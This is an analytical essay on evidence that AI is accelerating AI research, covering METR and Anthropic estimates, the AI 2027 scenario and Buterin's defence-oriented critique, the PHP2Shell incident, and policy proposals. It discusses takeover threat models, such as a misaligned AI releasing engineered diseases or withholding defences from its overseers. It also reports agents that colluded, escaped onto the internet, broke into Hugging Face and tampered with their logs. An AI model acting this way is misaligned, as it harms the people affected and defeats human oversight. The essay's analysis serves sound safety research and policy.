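Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation, which some of Kwa's colleagues dispute, assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that AI is improving at choosing what to try, which matters more for automation than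 how fast it writes code.

Under the version of its safety policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated when two conditions are met. Overall capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

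In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than twofold. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

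In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

This policy threshold is different from the critical threshold in premise 2. A company can double its pace of progress and stay at that pace for years without crossing the critical threshold, which requires progress to keep speeding up without more researchers or chips.

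### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gave a four-step argument that doubled progress implies a much larger effect on the people doing the research. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up, so for effective compute to grow twice as fast, software efficiency must grow more than twice as fast. If software and training compute each contributed half of the earlier growth rate, software now has to contribute 1.5 times that whole rate, which is three times its earlier contribution. If software contributed two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times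 for the software speedup, to allow for a smaller acceleration or one that AI only partly caused. This calculation assumes that the benchmark index tracks effective compute, so that twice the points per year means effective compute is growing twice as fast.

Researchers are only one input to better software, since they also need chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of each. To make software progress twice as fast with the same experiments, the researchers have to be four times as productive, and to make it three times as fast they have to be nine times as productive. The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights:

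| Weight of labour in research | Uplift for software progress 2 times as fast | Uplift for software progress 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |

The table also assumes that more labour can always make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu's data are inconclusive on this. If the assumption is wrong, no uplift would have been enough to produce the acceleration, which must have had another cause.

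The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need a growing uplift just to maintain the new pace. Since this has been happening for several months, Cotra thinks the uplift today may be about ten, though it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

The growth model from the previous section gives a rough check on the uplift of ten. Suppose *r* is 1 and software normally becomes three times as efficient each year. After four months at double pace, software is 1.4 times better than it would otherwise have been, so each improvement takes 1.4 times as much research. With equal weights, the uplift has to be (2 × 1.4)², or about 8. After a full year at double pace, it has to be (2 × 3)², or 36. An uplift of ten is therefore reasonable if AI has driven the acceleration for only a few months. If AI drove it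 for the whole year, either the true uplift is far above ten or one of the assumptions is wrong. A higher *r*, or a larger weight for labour, would lower the required uplift.

Cotra notes that ten is close to the figure Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. In a survey earlier in the year (METR, 2026), technical workers reported a median gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. The difference arises partly because people take on tasks they would not have bothered with before. If the same gap exists at Anthropic, a twelvefold gain in speed could mean much less than a twelvefold uplift.

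A tenfold uplift in Cotra's sense is also more than ten people's work. It is as if each researcher did everything, from reading to talking, ten times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same strict definition. It considers a true fourfold gain very unlikely, although staff reported a fourfold uplift from Mythos in April.

### Superintelligence within a year?

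Cotra ends by extrapolating the trend. If researchers now do a year's work in about a month, better AI should soon cut that time further, and each improvement would bring the next one sooner. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive and says it implies superintelligence within a year.

This assumes that the acceleration compounds, which the first three steps don't show. If Anthropic held its doubled pace, the next twelve months would bring two more years of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubled again over the year, from twice the old rate to four times, they would bring just under three. That much progress would cause serious trouble for anyone building defences. But superintelligence would arrive within a year only if the pace rose faster than that or if superintelligence were less than three years away at the old rate.

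Mowshowitz accepts the extrapolation more readily than most and thinks AI may be less than a year from fully automating its own improvement. But he says the extrapolation could fail if the estimates are wrong, bottlenecks appear, or the effects are smaller than expected. The public has no data on bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Two months earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had published a way to test the assumption of compounding. Their model uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent.

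Better software affects the discovery of further improvements in two ways. Directly, it can make the next ideas easier or harder to find. Indirectly, it makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. The elasticity of the indirect effect is the product of the elasticities of its steps, and adding the elasticity of the direct effect gives the total. If the total is above 1, making software 1 per cent better speeds up improvement by more than 1 per cent, so the percentage growth rate rises and the acceleration sustains itself. If the total is below 1, the speed of improvement rises by less than 1 per cent, so percentage growth slows unless people add researchers or chips.

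For a test against data, they rearrange this condition into three factors that must multiply to more than 1:

1. The return to research, which is *r*. They set it at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year.
2. The rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the unknown.
3. The rise in the index when software improves. From Epoch AI's data they estimate 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or about 15 points for a tenfold gain.

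The unknown therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Gaining one point on the index requires software that is about 15 per cent better, which requires about 15 per cent more research when *r* is 1. The loop sustains itself only if that point then makes research at least about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

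Cunningham and colleagues estimated the productivity gain per point by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies from around then had found no clear productivity gain from AI, but by April 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point would be lower still.

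It may also be lower because the uplift applies only to labour, which is just one part of research. They mention this but leave it out of the arithmetic. With Cotra's equal weights for labour and experiments, a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, and each point is worth a little over 4 per cent.

The 15 per cent is uncertain too. Their survey of the evidence includes an estimate that software efficiency, counted across all stages of development, improves tenfold a year. With that figure in place of threefold, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they estimate. But research inputs may also be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

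The 6.5 figure is also questionable because it rests on the assumption that a better algorithm is interchangeable with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others suggesting that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year for large models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Some software gains may therefore appear only when companies also train larger models. If so, with a fixed stock of chips, the feedback would be weaker than the calibration implies.

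Better models earn revenue, which pays for more chips, data and staff. The calibration also leaves out this loop, because it is slower. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year. The revenue loop can speed up AI progress even if software improvements alone can't, but it needs customers, lenders and places to build. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

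### Do the two findings conflict?

METR found that progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback from AI into further AI progress was too weak to sustain an acceleration. Both findings can be right, because feedback this weak still increases the progress that comes from people's work.

The effect is the same as in Fermi's pile just before it went critical, when each stray fission set off a long chain that eventually died out. At a feedback strength of 0.6 (9 per cent divided by 15 per cent), one unit of progress leads to another 0.6 units, then 0.36, then 0.22, and the total approaches 2.5. If people keep adding researchers and chips at the usual rate, progress in the model settles at 2.5 times its pace without feedback. At a strength of 0.5, it settles at twice that pace. So a company could go from almost no feedback to double the pace of progress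 and remain well below the critical threshold.

To tell the two apart, researchers would need to see whether the pace keeps rising after the strength of the feedback stops changing. One year of data from a company that was adding staff and chips throughout can't show that.

The studies also cover different periods. The 9 per cent is an average from early 2025 to mid-2026, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising, since each new model can take on work that earlier ones could not. The staff polls allow a rough estimate of its recent value. Reported uplift rose from 4 in April to about 12 in October. If the index rose five points in that time, roughly its average pace since early 2025, each point was worth about 25 per cent, or about 12 per cent if labour counts for only half of research. The threshold lies between these two figures. Both would be lower if the index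 rose faster, and neither poll deserves much weight, but such crude evidence no longer shows that Anthropic is clearly below the threshold.

Cotra's extrapolation and the calibration disagree mainly about the next year. Cotra projects that the recent acceleration will continue. Cunningham and colleagues say that if the feedback stays at its recent average strength, the acceleration will fade unless inputs keep growing, but they don't rule out stronger feedback. The safest reading is that AI research had not passed the critical threshold by mid-2026 and could pass it soon, though no public measurement is good enough to estimate when.

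### Narrow and broad capabilities

A real acceleration could also be limited to some AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in software depends only on the narrow ones. An AI system could therefore keep getting better at improving its own training efficiency while its judgment in business or medicine improved no faster than before, perhaps because those fields lack good training data.

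METR's evidence fits this possibility, since it comes mostly from tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Only some AI research tasks are like this. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but fail most complex debugging problems.

A narrow acceleration might also be temporary. If training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, then AI can at most halve the total computing power needed. Further progress would depend on the other process. Some parts can also improve only a little. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and until it stopped, it would look the same as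 the start of an explosion.

A narrow acceleration would still be dangerous for defenders. Finding flaws in software has a clear test of success, so attackers would probably benefit early. Programmers could use the same AI to write repairs, but it would do much less to speed up installing them. Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress if a system that was good only at optimising benchmarks discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

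### OpenAI's spending on AI coding

The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for AI coding suggests that AI's growing role in research is not limited to Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues read the rise as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research. That makes sense because OpenAI could have used the same chips for experiments, which took about 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024, according to an estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite.

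But the figure measures how much OpenAI spends on AI assistance, not how quickly its models are progressing. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less to grow a hundredfold, and it could still be small. METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence of an acceleration, because METR looked at how fast the models improved.

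## The AI 2027 scenario and whether defences could keep up

The doubled pace of progress that METR measured at Anthropic is close to what *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), had forecast for the end of 2026. The scenario describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and develops superintelligence by December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland has one of the best records in competitive forecasting. Scott Alexander rewrote the scenario to read like a story.

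### Nine months from automated coding to superintelligence

AI 2027 tracks how much AI speeds up work on algorithms. A speed-up of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to software, as Davidson and Houlden do, so a threefold speed-up in algorithms would only double the overall pace.

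| Date in the scenario | What the best AI can do | Speed-up of work on algorithms | Months since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help researchers write code | 1.5 times | – |
| January 2027 | Run experiments almost as well as the top human engineers | 3 times | about 10 |
| March 2027 | Do all of the coding | 4 times | 2 |
| Mid-2027 | Do most of OpenBrain's research | 10 times | about 3 |
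| August 2027 | Match the best human AI researcher, but faster and more cheaply | 25 times | about 2 |
| November 2027 | Far surpass every human at AI research | 250 times | 3 |
| December 2027 | Far surpass every human at every mental task | 2,000 times | 1 |

The last three rows come from AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which estimates how long each step would take people without AI, then divides by the speed-up. Going from matching the best human researcher to far surpassing everyone would take people 19 years. That becomes nine months at 25 times the normal speed and four weeks at 250 times. The speed-up rises from 25 to 250 during the step, so the estimate is three or four months. The next step, to superintelligence, would take people 95 years, or about two months with the speed-up.

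Estimates like these have little basis, as the forecast acknowledges. Its 80 per cent range for the 19 years is 2.3 to 380 years, and for the 95 years it is 2.4 to a million. If the first step needed 380 years of human work, it would take about six years even with these speed-ups. The forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80 per cent range from June 2027 to some time after 2100. AI 2027 itself states that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

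A 2,000-fold speed-up also couldn't last. If people would have reached the limits of an approach after five to ten years, AI working a hundred times faster would reach them after 18 to 37 days.

AI 2027 has two endings. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, OpenBrain slows down and switches to systems whose reasoning people can read. In the other, it carries on for fear of losing to China. The leading American and Chinese systems, neither of which has the aims its makers intended, then merge into one called Consensus-1. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen engineered diseases that spread quietly, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors.

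About two and a half years pass between superintelligence and this attack, because the AI first needs enough robots and factories to manage without people. That is much longer than the takeoff and long enough to install air filters in a great many buildings, but whether anyone would do so depends on who directs the work in those years.

### How the forecast has aged

In a note from November 2025, the authors explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for superintelligence when they published the scenario, but that their median dates were somewhat later. They never said it would probably arrive by 2027. They have also pushed their dates back. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* records a small delay in May 2025, after Lifland took account of criticism, and a larger revision followed in December. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario,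 predicts that AI will fully automate coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did. A large part of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it can do all the coding.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that this correction went too far. Under the scenario's assumptions, Anthropic's doubled overall pace corresponds to a threefold speed-up in algorithms, which OpenBrain reaches in January 2027. METR's wider range corresponds to an algorithmic speed-up of 1.6 to 5 times, and the scenario's late-2026 figures of 2 to 3 times are well within it.

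This match is weak evidence for the rest of the scenario. METR studied one company, and other causes may explain part of the speed-up there. The scenario's next stage is also much harder to reach. AI would have to do all of OpenBrain's coding by March 2027, and in October Anthropic's AI still needed people for the most important work. AI 2027 describes its own forecast as much less grounded after 2026, when the effects of AI on AI research begin to compound.

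### Buterin's case for defence

Most critics of *AI 2027* attacked its dates. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts them for the sake of argument in *My response to AI 2027*, although he expects superhuman AI later. He objects that in the scenario the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. By 2029 the scenario's doctors can cure cancer and even ageing, yet a year later people have no better protection from an epidemic than they have today. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

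Buterin would start the defence against disease with ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet lamps, which work on any airborne infection and require nothing of the people in the room. He adds sensors that can spot a virus nobody has seen before, tests that detect infection within hours, and treatments that strengthen the immune system in general. He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold, early warning threefold, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5, an 18-fold reduction in total. Cleaner air alone would make COVID-19, with a reproduction number of 2 to 3, die out. All three measures together would only just stop the spread of measles, whose reproduction number is usually put at 12 to 18.

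These figures are less reassuring for the weapon in the scenario, because people would stay at home only if the sensors identified a quiet infection as dangerous. Without early warning, the reduction falls from 18-fold to sixfold. Buterin also says his measures would not cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise). He thinks neither could kill everyone suddenly, so people would have more chance to respond.

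His argument doesn't require a perfect defence, because an AI that already held a powerful position would have a lot to lose from a failed attack, and even a good chance of partial failure might deter it. But the AI could wait and prepare a better attack, in which case deterrence would last only as long as the defences kept improving.

Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than most specialists. He argues that attackers would find many bugs if they alone had a superintelligent tool for finding them, but if developers had one too, they could run it on every program before release, and eventually the most important software would have no serious flaws left. He expects bugs to remain where it is hard to specify what a program should do, and in unimportant software, where companies prefer new features to fewer faults. His evidence for the trend towards fewer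 bugs is thin, because it comes from a survey of bug rates that he had an AI research tool compile. His reasoning is stronger, but it works best for new code, and much of the world runs on old code that its owners rarely update.

An AI could avoid these defences by persuading people not to build them. Buterin proposes giving people AI that runs on their own devices and serves their interests, so that they have help almost as capable as the AI trying to persuade them. He mentions Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. He also wants people to get their information from many separate places, so that no single system can control it all. Equipping everybody within a few years would be very difficult, but he thinks it might be enough to start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the decisions.

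These ideas belong to a programme that Buterin calls d/acc, short for defensive or decentralised acceleration. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone much more power to attack or control others. In *My response to AI 2027*, he describes this as armouring the sheep when others would hunt down the wolves. The approach fails if Consensus-1 already runs the world's police and armies, can hack every country's defences at once, or controls information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. Buterin therefore opposes helping one well-meaning company get far ahead, because nobody else could resist its AI if it had the wrong aims.

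### Who would build the defences?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a single dominant AI is dangerous, that hostility to open models carries risks, and that longer timelines leave more room for defences. He also said that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario. His main objection was that in the race ending, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Someone would have to build the loyal analyst on each person's phone, and by the time a university or small company could do so, OpenBrain's AI might already be working to stop them.

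The AI researcher Abram Demski made the same objection more generally. In the scenario, every useful defence comes from AI, and all the best AI systems belong to one coalition. If filters or vaccines could block a takeover, the coalition could design bad ones or none. An attacker can also look for a weakness the defenders missed, while the defenders have to guess which one it will exploit. Demski expects a superintelligence to find a better method than any that people can list, so showing that three particular methods could be blocked is weak evidence that a takeover would fail. This argument has some merit, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, because it applies to every possible defence.

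Tom Davidson doubted that an AI could hold back its best ideas without revealing itself. If OpenBrain asked its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately asked human experts for theirs, any excellent idea that the AI had left out would give staff a reason for suspicion and an example to train against. Kokotajlo replied that the public already tolerates such omissions. OpenAI could do far more to prevent a few people from gaining too much power, he said, but nobody takes each missing reform as proof of bad intentions, because people disagree about which reforms matter. An AI could likewise pursue many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought the outcome would depend on whether OpenBrain's employees were united, because it would be harder for an AI to satisfy a whole company demanding defences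 than a few worried people inside one.

They also disagreed about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI (one that has the aims its makers intended) would lose if it were six months behind. The scenario's speed-ups help explain why. When algorithmic research runs at three times its normal speed, six months equals a year and a half of ordinary research, and at 25 times it equals more than twelve years. Davidson answered that physical infrastructure takes years to build whoever designs it, so a six-month design delay matters much less. Each seems right about a different kind of attack. A research lead could be decisive in hacking, where a new method can be used at once. But an attacker that needs factories and robots has to wait for them to be built, and people may notice the construction.

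Buterin assumes that several AI systems will be close in ability and that some of them will serve people outside the leading company. His critics assume either that one system is far ahead or that the few leading systems have similar faults. More companies don't guarantee more independent defenders because, as Demski pointed out, the companies train their systems with similar methods and data. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during the takeoff, but at least one would also need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months. Finnveden added that several misaligned systems might cooperate against people and share the gains. Another reader suggested that one of them might side with humanity in return for a bigger share, though people would have no way to make it keep its promise.

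Defences built before the takeoff avoid part of this problem. An air filter fitted in 2027 keeps working no matter whose side a later AI is on, and engineers can check it without trusting any AI. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, beginning with preparations that people could start now, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds each tool and when. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would prepare in time, and asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. His question is fair, because such an AI would not need to be superintelligent.

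### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A security incident in 2026 tested some of these claims. PHP is a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October its developers released urgent fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether "Black October" was a real emergency or an overreaction.

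The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing something else. The security team worked out several possible repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing software, and the team couldn't reach the consensus it needed. Nobody had found a way to use the flaw in an attack, so work on it stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this delay a "structural failure".

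On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI each reported the same underlying fault during reviews that used AI. The reports made the danger clear, and fixing the fault became the Foundation's top priority. The fix took 71 days, and people worked around the clock at times. AI helped them check and sort reports, but a person made every decision and worked on every patch. AI also added to the work. Between the start of July and mid-October, the team reviewed more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

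The developers planned to keep the flaws secret until the fix was ready, but news of them leaked on 20 October. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif had accidentally published a video of a working attack, and that another firm distributed software containing the fix before the agreed time, which gave attackers a chance to study it. The Foundation brought its release forward by a day. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, limited access.

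Somebody may have known about the flaws earlier. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of reports from the time, quotes Amazon's security staff as saying they found an attempted attack on one of their decoy servers dated 17 October, four days before the fix. They could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw.

Most attacks failed. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* confirms that by 26 October attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation. On 28 October, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches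 U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) described a more serious break-in, which showed signs of AI assistance and which investigators suspect had links to China.

These events support Buterin's argument fairly well. Several companies had AI that could find the flaws, used it for defence, and told the developers more than two months before the public knew. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's statement that advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did. Two teams independently found the same flaw and reported it on the same day, so attackers with similar tools could probably have found it soon. October would have gone much worse if attackers had been the only ones with such tools.

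But the defenders were lucky as well as fast, because the flaws were harder to exploit on ordinary servers than the first demonstrations suggested. The case also isn't a test of the critics' main worry, because the AI systems involved did what their users wanted, and nobody had to ask whether OpenAI's model was hiding the worst flaw.

Websites could install the fix within hours of its release, and the hosting company DreamHost had covered its entire network by the next day. But the release came 71 days after the August reports and about two years after the first signs. In *AI 2027*, 71 days is most of the time between an AI that matches the best human researcher and one that far surpasses everyone. Many servers will take even longer. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable systems may never get the patch, partly because the developers no longer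 support old versions. The October repair was also incomplete. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which remained from that repair.

Software is close to the best case for a fast defence. Once the fix existed, copying it cost almost nothing, and worried owners could switch their sites off for a few hours with little harm. A hospital can't do without clean air while it waits for filters, and each filter has to be manufactured and installed. Even the fastest COVID-19 vaccine took eleven months. These slower defences face the same kind of delay before work properly begins. For the software fix, that delay came from disagreement, a small staff and a lack of proof that the danger was real. Better AI provided the proof in August, and extra funding helped with staffing. The Foundation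 is now letting its security team decide by majority, which needed no new technology and could have been done in 2024.

### What sets the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and its effects to be transformative, but argue that the speed of those effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on what AI can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They urge governments to reform institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

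The PHP case supports their view of organisations, since finding the flaw was easier than agreeing what to do about it. But slow organisations don't necessarily give defenders more time. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander separates obstacles to AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from obstacles to using AI, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. He writes that takeoff lasts decades if both kinds are serious. Defenders would be worst off if only the obstacles to using AI were serious, and the argument about organisations doesn't rule that out. An attacker would face some of the same delays if it needed banks, factories or officials to cooperate, but not if it needed only access to computers.

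Forecasters disagree about how soon such a race could begin. In METR's pilot study of August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave low chances of a tripling in the growth of effective compute. They answered before most of the acceleration at Anthropic, and both groups might give higher figures today.

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is strong evidence about problems where a computer can check the answer, but weaker evidence about choosing which experiments are worth running, or about medicine and politics, where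 the gap that Kapoor and his co-authors describe would matter most.

Two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a more cautious forecast in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is just over two years away, so a defence that takes three years to build would not be ready in time even if work began today.

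## Proposals to slow AI progress or build defences earlier

To have defences ready in time, people can slow AI progress, start building defences sooner, or do some of both. Chan and colleagues, who calculated that a year's AI progress could happen in five weeks, recommend both. Several of them hold senior posts at AI companies, though Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

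Under one set of proposals, governments would find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to slow or halt an intelligence explosion, and prepare for its effects. Better information would let people start building defences earlier, because they would see the danger sooner. Slower progress would give them more time to build, and preparation would make defences quicker to put in place.

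### Seeing inside the companies

Companies use their newest AI systems internally before releasing them, so a company could automate most of its research before anyone outside noticed. In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and several universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of their best coding and research systems for their own use. The 25 researchers disagreed about whether regulators should set fixed red lines, but almost all favoured more transparency.

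Outsiders might also struggle to interpret what they could see. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says some observers see AI-assisted research as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others think it is as ordinary as replacing paper with spreadsheets. Both groups could expect AI to write a growing share of the code for a while, so that trend alone can't show who is right.

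Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to report more specific figures to governments and outside auditors. To estimate how likely an explosion is, auditors would need to know how a company divides its research spending between people, chips for experiments, and chips for running AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu had to guess much of this. To notice an explosion starting, auditors would need to know how much of the research AI does and how fast algorithms are improving. They would also need reports on accidents and how companies supervise AI in important research decisions. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did something an outside evaluator would consider a problem. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

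Some companies already publish figures voluntarily. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. That is a useful warning, but each company decides what to count and can stop publishing at any time. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting laws either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which figures to report.

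They also suggest placing auditors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at power plants. A resident auditor could show a regulator the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, without publishing it.

If auditors noticed an acceleration six months sooner, people would have six more months to build defences. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a precise test for whether an intelligence explosion has begun. If emergency powers took effect only after officials agreed that one had begun, disagreement over the definition could use up the extra time.

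### Ways to slow or halt automated research

Regulators could allow a company to expand its automated research only after it had adequate safeguards, such as reliable monitoring. They could also limit how much AI's capabilities may increase within a given period. Ord mentions similar options, including monthly speed limits, compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels of ability, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement.

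Stopping research in an emergency also takes preparation. Chan and colleagues want governments to work out with AI companies and data centre operators how to pause particular research jobs. Pausing those jobs would be much less disruptive than switching off a whole data centre, which might also be running hospital software.

They would also require companies to run some tests on networks with no outside connection. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, about 1,200 of its AI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Instead they found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A physically separate network would make such an escape much harder, though it would be less convenient for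 researchers.

Some measures would change what AI is used for. Governments could give prizes or computing power to people who use AI for research on safety or neglected diseases, or promise to buy what they develop. This would make some defences faster to build without slowing AI, so companies would have less reason to resist it.

### What a speed limit could gain

Chan and colleagues don't propose a number for the speed limit. As an illustration, suppose AI progress has reached ten times its old pace, so that ten years' worth takes one year. If a limit held companies to twice the old pace, the same progress would take five years.

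Suppose that AI could do irreversible harm at the end of those ten years' worth of progress, and that a defence takes four years to build. If people started building it immediately, it would be ready three years too late without the limit and a year early with it.

The result depends heavily on when the limit starts. Each month at ten times the old pace produces ten months' worth of progress, which would have taken five months under the limit. Each month of delay therefore leaves defenders with four fewer months.

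| When the limit starts | Time until AI has made ten years' worth of progress | A four-year defence is |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 5 years | 1 year early |
| After 3 months | 4 years | Just in time |
| After 6 months | 3 years | 1 year late |
| Never | 1 year | 3 years late |

A legislature that waited for clear proof of an intelligence explosion before drafting a law would almost certainly fail to pass it within those first three months. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments have to prepare such measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

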